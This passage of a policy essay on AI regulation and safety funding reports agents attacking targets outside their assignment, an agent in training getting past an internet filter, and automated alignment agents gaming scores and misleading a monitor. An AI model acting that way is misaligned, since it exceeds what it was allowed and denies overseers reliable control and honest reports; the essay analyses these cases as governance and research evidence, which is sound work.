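The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a reportable incident. A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. A model's deception of its developer can qualify without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so it is debatable whether the exception applied. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when a developer has good reason to believe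 that an incident has occurred, so it helps little if the developer is slow to notice, as OpenAI was.

The table compares the two kinds of rule.

| Danger | Rules on uses | Rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI in a medical device | Cover it directly | Help only if the underlying model is at fault |
| Police surveillance with facial recognition | Can restrict or ban it | Usually miss it, because the tool is narrow |
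| A specialised tool that helps design pathogens | Miss it if the listed uses leave it out | Miss it if they cover only general-purpose models |
| A misaligned agent used only by its developer | Usually miss it | Can cover it if they include internal use |

A government that takes both orderings seriously needs both kinds of rule, plus a separate rule for specialised biological tools. When officials have little capacity, rules on models should come first, because there are fewer developers to supervise and a general agent would leave less time to catch up. However, the EU's delay means people affected by automated decisions about jobs or benefits will wait longer for protection, even though those decisions require no further advance in AI.

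### Commitments that take effect at a threshold

A measure that would be too burdensome today may be worth preparing for later. A government could decide now to require licenses for AI developers if a model reaches a certain capability, and leave the market alone until then. This commitment reduces the harm from guessing the order wrongly if the government can detect in time that a model has reached the threshold, and can still keep its commitment when doing so becomes difficult.

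AI companies have made commitments of this kind in their safety policies, but Anthropic's record shows that these can be fragile. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge therefore no longer applies in a close race, when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners.

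Anthropic's argument has some force, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. A RAND model of AI races suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until there are ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. CFG had been unsure whether a leading company would find a way to continue if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, and Anthropic removed the general obligation to stop before this was tested.

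The engrossed Illinois bill would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping the pledge. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but they can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would therefore have had to explain its decision, which is useful.

OpenAI's response to a dangerous level of cyber capability is a better precedent. Its safety policy defines "High" and "Critical" as successive risk levels, each with its own safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's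 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, even before the company was certain that Astra had crossed it. But OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after designating it Critical, so the designation led to restrictions rather than a lasting halt. The restrictions also depend on safeguards that OpenAI can switch off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version without those safeguards, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

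On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Limits on customers' access could not have prevented this, because the agent was still in training. OpenAI responded seriously by pausing training that month, but no outsider had the power to require the pause.

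These cases suggest that governments should write the most important thresholds into law. A legal duty could bind competitors at the same time, which would weaken each company's excuse that it achieves nothing by stopping alone. Independent evaluators should measure model capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally. The law should also name the official who acts when a threshold is crossed, and legislators should fund the response in advance. If economic transformation comes first, a sustained fall in wages as a share of national income could trigger income support. If general agents come first, a model's ability to complete long research projects without help could trigger continuous audits and a licence requirement for further training.

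The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. Suppose officials need a year to set up a licensing system, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. After three doublings, that length will be eight times what it was at the start of the year. If officials want the system ready before AI can complete a 160-hour project, they have to start by the time it can complete a 20-hour one. Evaluators would also need tests that are reliable at 20 hours, which was beyond the limit of METR's tests in May 2026.

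## Dividing research effort and money between the orderings

A government can pass rules for both orderings at once, but a research grant pays particular people to work on particular problems. To divide a budget well, a funder needs to know which problems matter under which ordering and how much good extra money would do in each.

### Sorting research by where it pays off

The table sorts some common kinds of safety research. The placements are judgements, and several would change if the research took a different form.

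| Research | Pays off mainly under | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that survive retraining of open-weight models | Transformation-first | Attackers can use these models before any general agent exists |
| Effects of AI on wages, bargaining power and mental health | Transformation-first | The harm grows as more people use AI |
| Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | General-agent-first | People cannot check such a system's work directly |
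| Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research | General-agent-first | The danger may begin inside a laboratory |
| Tests that a model cannot recognise as tests | Both | Developers rely on test results under either ordering |
| Ways to monitor and interrupt agents at work | Both | Limited services and general agents can both go wrong |
| Disease surveillance and faster security fixes | Both | They help whether a person or an AI system caused the attack |
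| Tools for better collective judgement | Both, if they arrive in time | Governments and laboratories have to make hard decisions quickly |

Tools for collective judgement include AI systems that make forecasts, check claims or help negotiators find terms they can all accept. Forethought wants researchers to find ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are, then encourage people to adopt the trustworthy ones. People would have years to test them if the economy changed gradually, but officials might have barely begun to use them if a general agent appeared suddenly.

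Research on overseeing very capable systems gives companies more reason to build them, because it helps companies get useful work from systems they do not fully understand. The research may still be worth funding, but a funder should count this effect against it.

### What existing agendas cover

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) groups technical safety priorities into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Societal resilience is only a subsection of control. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song drafted the list, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025.

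At a second conference, in May 2026, the participants made resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also paid more attention to what AI companies do internally, asking for basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research and for ways to verify AI systems that oversee other AI systems. The revision does not favour either ordering, because resilience is especially valuable if narrow tools cause harm first, while the work on internal use matters most if a general agent comes first.

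The Singapore agenda is more useful for finding projects than for dividing money among them. Its contributors did not agree on how to rank the priorities, and they did not suggest a budget for any of them. They also left out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A funder who followed the agenda closely would probably spend too little on specialised tools and on the institutions that have to deal with them.

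Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which gives more weight to general agents. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer safety techniques that developers can add quickly to today's training methods. They allow for very fast progress, but not for a single jump from current chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete. They also postpone work on novel risks from superintelligence. Some of their research could still help with structural risks, because a regulator can require models to follow a rule only if developers know how to train them to do so.

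No public breakdown of safety spending by ordering seems to exist, but Todd gives rough headcounts in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his list of priorities, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed up AI. He thinks only tens of people work on a group of longer-term questions that includes gradual disempowerment, digital minds and the governance of space. Headcounts are a poor substitute for budgets, and his may leave out economists who study wages. Still, if he is even roughly right, gradual disempowerment receives a tiny part of the field's effort.

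A funder could pay someone to sort the past two years of safety grants by whether they address economic transformation coming first or general AI agents coming first. This would cost little compared with the grants themselves, and the results would make the rule below much easier to use.

### The rule for a split

Suppose a funder spends a share *x* of its budget on work that helps only if economic transformation comes first, and the rest on work that helps only if general AI agents come first. The probability that transformation comes first is *p*. The first kind of work has leverage *a* and the second has leverage *b*, where leverage is how much harm a given percentage increase in spending on that work would prevent if its ordering occurred. Leverage is high when a lot is at stake and extra work makes a real difference.

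Research usually has diminishing returns, since the best projects get money first. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Apart from a constant, the expected benefit is then

*p*·*a*·ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*)·*b*·ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, the funder gains nothing by moving a dollar in either direction, so the two marginal benefits are equal:

*p*·*a* / *x* = (1 − *p*)·*b* / (1 − *x*).

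Solving for *x* gives the transformation-first share:

*x* = *p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*).

If *p* is 0.4 and leverage is equal, the share is 40%. If work on general agents has twice the leverage, the share falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 25%.

If returns are constant, each million dollars achieves as much as the one before, and the funder should put everything into transformation-first work when *p*·*a* is larger than (1 − *p*)·*b*, and everything into agents-first work when it is smaller. At *p* = 0.4 and equal leverage, transformation-first work would get nothing, even though the odds are fairly close.

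Constant returns are unrealistic for the whole field but often about right for a small funder, whose grants barely change how much work gets done. Such a funder should give to whichever kind of work is below its best share of the field's total spending. Suppose the field spends $100 million, and the best split is 25% for transformation-first work and 75% for general-agent-first work. If other funders spend $15 million on the first and $75 million on the second, a funder with the remaining $10 million should spend all of it on transformation-first work, which brings that work's share to 25%.

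Other funders may react, however. If a large foundation sees the new money and moves $5 million of its own to work on the other ordering, the small funder achieves only half of what it intended. Funders can avoid some of this by telling each other their plans before they make grants.

### When shared work earns its place

Some projects help under both orderings, but under each one they help less than a project specialised for it. We can say that a shared project has an effectiveness of 0.7 under an ordering if a dollar spent on it does as much good as 70 cents spent on work specialised for that ordering.

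At the best split, the last dollar has the same expected benefit, *k*, whichever specialised work it funds. Suppose a shared project is 0.7 times as effective as specialised work under transformation-first and 0.5 times as effective under general-agent-first. A dollar spent on it brings 0.7*k* + 0.5*k* = 1.2*k*, which is more than *k*, so the project is worth funding. In general, shared work is worth funding if its two effectiveness figures add up to more than 1. The probability *p* does not appear in this test because it is already factored into the best split.

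A project that scores 0.9 under one ordering and −0.3 under the other fails, because the sum is only 0.6. A negative score means the project does harm under that ordering. For example, a powerful open-weight model might help hospitals find their own security flaws but also help careless developers build general agents.

The test can give the wrong answer when the field's spending is far from the best split. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and leverage is equal, so 40% should go to transformation-first work, but the field spends only 20% on it. Another dollar is worth 0.4/0.2 = 2 if spent on that work and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if spent on general-agent-first work. The shared project from the first example is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 1.8, which is less than 2. The funder should therefore fill the gap with specialised transformation-first work before paying for the shared project.

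The test also does not determine how much shared work to fund. If the scores stayed at 0.7 and 0.5 at any level of funding, the best portfolio at these odds would be 80% shared work and 20% specialised work on general agents. Transformation-first would get the equivalent of 56% of the budget in specialised work instead of 40%, and general-agent-first would still get the equivalent of 60%. In practice, good shared projects run out well before they take up 80% of the budget. The funder should therefore keep checking the scores as it spends, and count what the shared projects contribute to each ordering before dividing the rest.

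### How much the inputs matter

The next table gives the transformation-first share for different probabilities and leverage ratios, assuming logarithmic returns.

| Probability of transformation-first | *b* is half of *a* | *b* equals *a* | *b* is twice *a* | *b* is four times *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |

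Leverage matters just as much as the probabilities, which people argue about a great deal. Two funders who both put *p* at 0.4 could reasonably choose shares of 57% and 14% if they estimate leverage differently. Doubling *b* relative to *a* has the same effect on the share as halving the odds of transformation-first.

Avoiding neglect of either ordering is much more important than finding the exact split. If the right share for one ordering is 40% and the funder gives it 25%, the loss is equivalent to wasting about 5% of the budget. The loss rises to 27% of the budget if the funder gives it only 10%, and to 43% if the funder gives it 5%.

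This reassurance depends partly on assuming logarithmic returns, which make leaving a side with no money infinitely bad, so the formula always funds both. If returns diminish more slowly, the split becomes more extreme. For example, if it takes four times the money to double the benefit, then with *p* at 0.4 and *b* at twice *a*, the transformation-first share is 10% instead of 25%. A funder should ask grant reviewers what they would have done with half as much money and with twice as much. Their answers would be rough, but they would be a better basis for choosing a curve than how easy it is to solve.

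The formula also assumes that one of the two orderings occurs. If general capability emerges from a network, or economic transformation and general agents arrive together, neither specialised portfolio fits well. This is another reason to favour shared projects when the scores are close.

### The case for betting on a sudden general agent

Someone who thinks a general agent will arrive suddenly could argue for a high value of *b* because AI would attract little attention before the breakthrough, so a small group of researchers could have an unusually large influence. The stakes would also be extreme, and planning would be easier in one respect, because the agent would arrive among institutions much like today's.

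Forethought accepts that work on later transitions could have extra influence because it is neglected, but sees reasons to put more into the early ones. Only people alive before the first transition can prepare for it, while later transitions can also be worked on by later people, and the number of people paying attention to AI will probably grow. Today's researchers can also predict an early change better than a distant one. And once AI can do this kind of research, it could produce far more work on later problems than people had done in advance.

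The argument from growing attention is strong when returns diminish. Adding one researcher to a question that 50 people study increases the effort by 2%. If 5,000 people are studying it five years later, adding one increases the effort by only 0.02%. However, this argument supports working on neglected questions with early deadlines, some of which concern general agents.

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers when to do work, possibly over decades, to reduce risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that, other things equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later. It applies this to AI and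 suggests that people may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon. Those scenarios might be unlikely, but nobody would have time to deal with them later.

Cotton-Barratt also co-wrote Forethought's case for the early transitions. But his 2015 argument depends on when dangers arrive, which their order alone does not determine. If a general agent could arrive in two years and economic transformation would take ten, the argument supports work on the agent's dangers. It supports work on unemployment if narrow tools could cause mass unemployment in three years and a general agent is fifteen years away. A funder should therefore estimate when each danger might begin as well as which would come first.

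The best reason to set *b* above *a* is that a misaligned general agent could do permanent damage, whereas people can recover from many of the harms of narrow tools. Neglect is a weaker reason than it was, now that the heads of leading laboratories publicly discuss slowing down, and by Todd's headcounts gradual disempowerment is far more neglected. Any ratio of *b* to *a* between one and four seems defensible, but the high end requires confidence that today's research would still be useful to people facing the agent. Forethought doubts this, writing that in practice people often seem badly placed to help in the sudden scenario.

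The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* suggests that a community's best strategy is probably to mix work aimed at different dates. Long projects, such as training new researchers, have to start early under either ordering, but a study of one model's behaviour can often wait until the model exists.

### Alignment research done by AI

Forethought's point about automation could make *b* much smaller. If AI systems can soon do most alignment research, a funder might achieve little by paying people to do it now. The best test of this so far had encouraging results, but it used the kind of problem that is easiest to automate.

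In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), invasion of privacy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the faulty models were small open-weight ones. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was in its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

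For each fault, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring system read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
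5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability.
6. The agents read each other's results on a shared forum and tried again.

The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden and tested the best methods on larger models.

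According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers offered ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that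 chose their own direction.

The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours of work.

Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is the result that matters most for general agents, because people hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. But it is weaker than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final figure, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

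The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from cheating attempts, but they note that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

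The larger problem is that many alignment questions have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Someone has to judge what test results imply about a system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter, and combine many pieces of evidence that may share a mistaken assumption. People are bad at both tasks, so training an AI system to satisfy human reviewers would tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of one might be the release of a dangerous system.

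Anthropic's experience supports this concern. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking task it can complete only by going beyond the permitted targets. The test is useful, but Anthropic knew to build it only because the failure had already happened.

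A study published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked in teams, and seemed to do better when they could read each other's results.

A funder should therefore lower its estimate of the leverage of some alignment work, but not all. It makes more sense to pay people to discover new faults, build tests for them and check the work of automated researchers than to adjust training methods for faults that already have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest tools that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, which automated researchers could then use.

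Automated research can also help if economic transformation comes first. Privacy violations, social bias and compliance with harmful requests already matter in ordinary products. A benchmark for one of these faults is partly useful under both orderings, since developers can use it to improve today's services and to practise aligning later systems.

### Trying to change the order

A funder might try to change *p* as well as estimate it. Forethought thinks the sudden path is unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI, so that people have better tools when superintelligence arrives. Systems that help people coordinate or that automate safety research would be good candidates. Funders could invest in these technologies, encourage people to adopt them, or slow down other technologies.

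Funding work to influence whether economic transformation or general AI agents come first only makes sense if the order can still change. More than 100,000 people are working to speed up AI, so a few grants are unlikely to decide it. A funder is more likely to make a difference by supporting a tool that companies have little reason to build, such as one that helps rival governments verify an agreement. A tool with a large market will probably be built anyway.

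The attempt could also speed up general agents. A good forecasting assistant may need better planning and longer memory, both of which an agent could use. Revenue from the assistant may help a laboratory buy more computing power.

Suppose the expected harm is 20 units under transformation-first and 50 under general-agent-first. If the probability of transformation-first, *p*, is 0.4, the average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38. A programme that raises *p* to 0.45 would reduce the average to 36.5 if nothing else changed. But suppose the programme also makes general agents arrive sooner, which leaves less time for alignment work and raises the harm under general-agent-first to 53. The average is then 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 53, or about 38.2, which is slightly worse than without the programme even though transformation-first has become more likely.

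Early access is another danger, because a tool that makes cooperation easier can also help a small group conspire against everyone else. People outside the group would have a strong reason to stop it, but could do so only if they found out in time and organised themselves. A comment on Lizka Vaintrob's post points out that it is often easier to check whether a proposal would concentrate power than to design one that would not. This helps defenders only if they can see the proposal, so a government or company can remove the advantage by planning in secret.

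A cautious funder would support this kind of technology only if it passed the shared-work test without counting any benefit from changing the order. The grant could require the developer to use existing models, publish its tests, and give opposition parties and smaller countries access at the same time as governments. The funder should also compare decisions made with and without the tool, because a popular tool can still give bad advice. If a few powerful organisations make up most of the early users, the funder should stop paying for expansion until others have access.

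### Revising the split

A funder should decide in advance how much a new result would change its estimates. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away evidence that threatens its existing grants.

Suppose a funder has $20 million a year for specialised work and a *p* of 0.4, and work on general agents has twice the leverage of transformation-first work. The funder spends 25%, or $5 million, on transformation-first work. In November 2026, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Suppose also that METR repeats the test a year later and its staff adopt several of the designs. The funder decided beforehand that this result would be three times as likely if general agents were going to come first.

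The odds of transformation-first were 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The new result lowers them to 2 to 9, so *p* falls from 0.4 to 2/11, or about 0.18. If leverage stays the same, the transformation-first share falls from 25% to 10%, which is $2 million.

But the result could also change the leverage. If AI can design good evaluations, it may be able to do some of the alignment work the funder was paying people to do. If the leverage of the two kinds of work became equal, the share would be 18%, or about $3.6 million. The funder would still move money towards general agents, but less than half as much.

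Evidence for transformation-first would move the split the other way. Suppose narrow tools accelerated growth for several years while AI models still failed METR's test, and the funder considered this three times as likely under transformation-first. The odds, starting again from 2 to 3, would become 2 to 1. With the original leverage, the share would rise to 50%, or $10 million.

Grants make it hard to move money this quickly. If a third of the $5 million in transformation-first grants came up for renewal each year and the funder renewed none of them, spending would be $3.3 million after one year and would not fall below $2 million until the second. A funder who had kept $4 million in reserve and divided the other $16 million in the original proportions could immediately put the whole reserve into work on general agents, which would reduce the transformation-first share from 25% to 20% without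 cancelling any grants.
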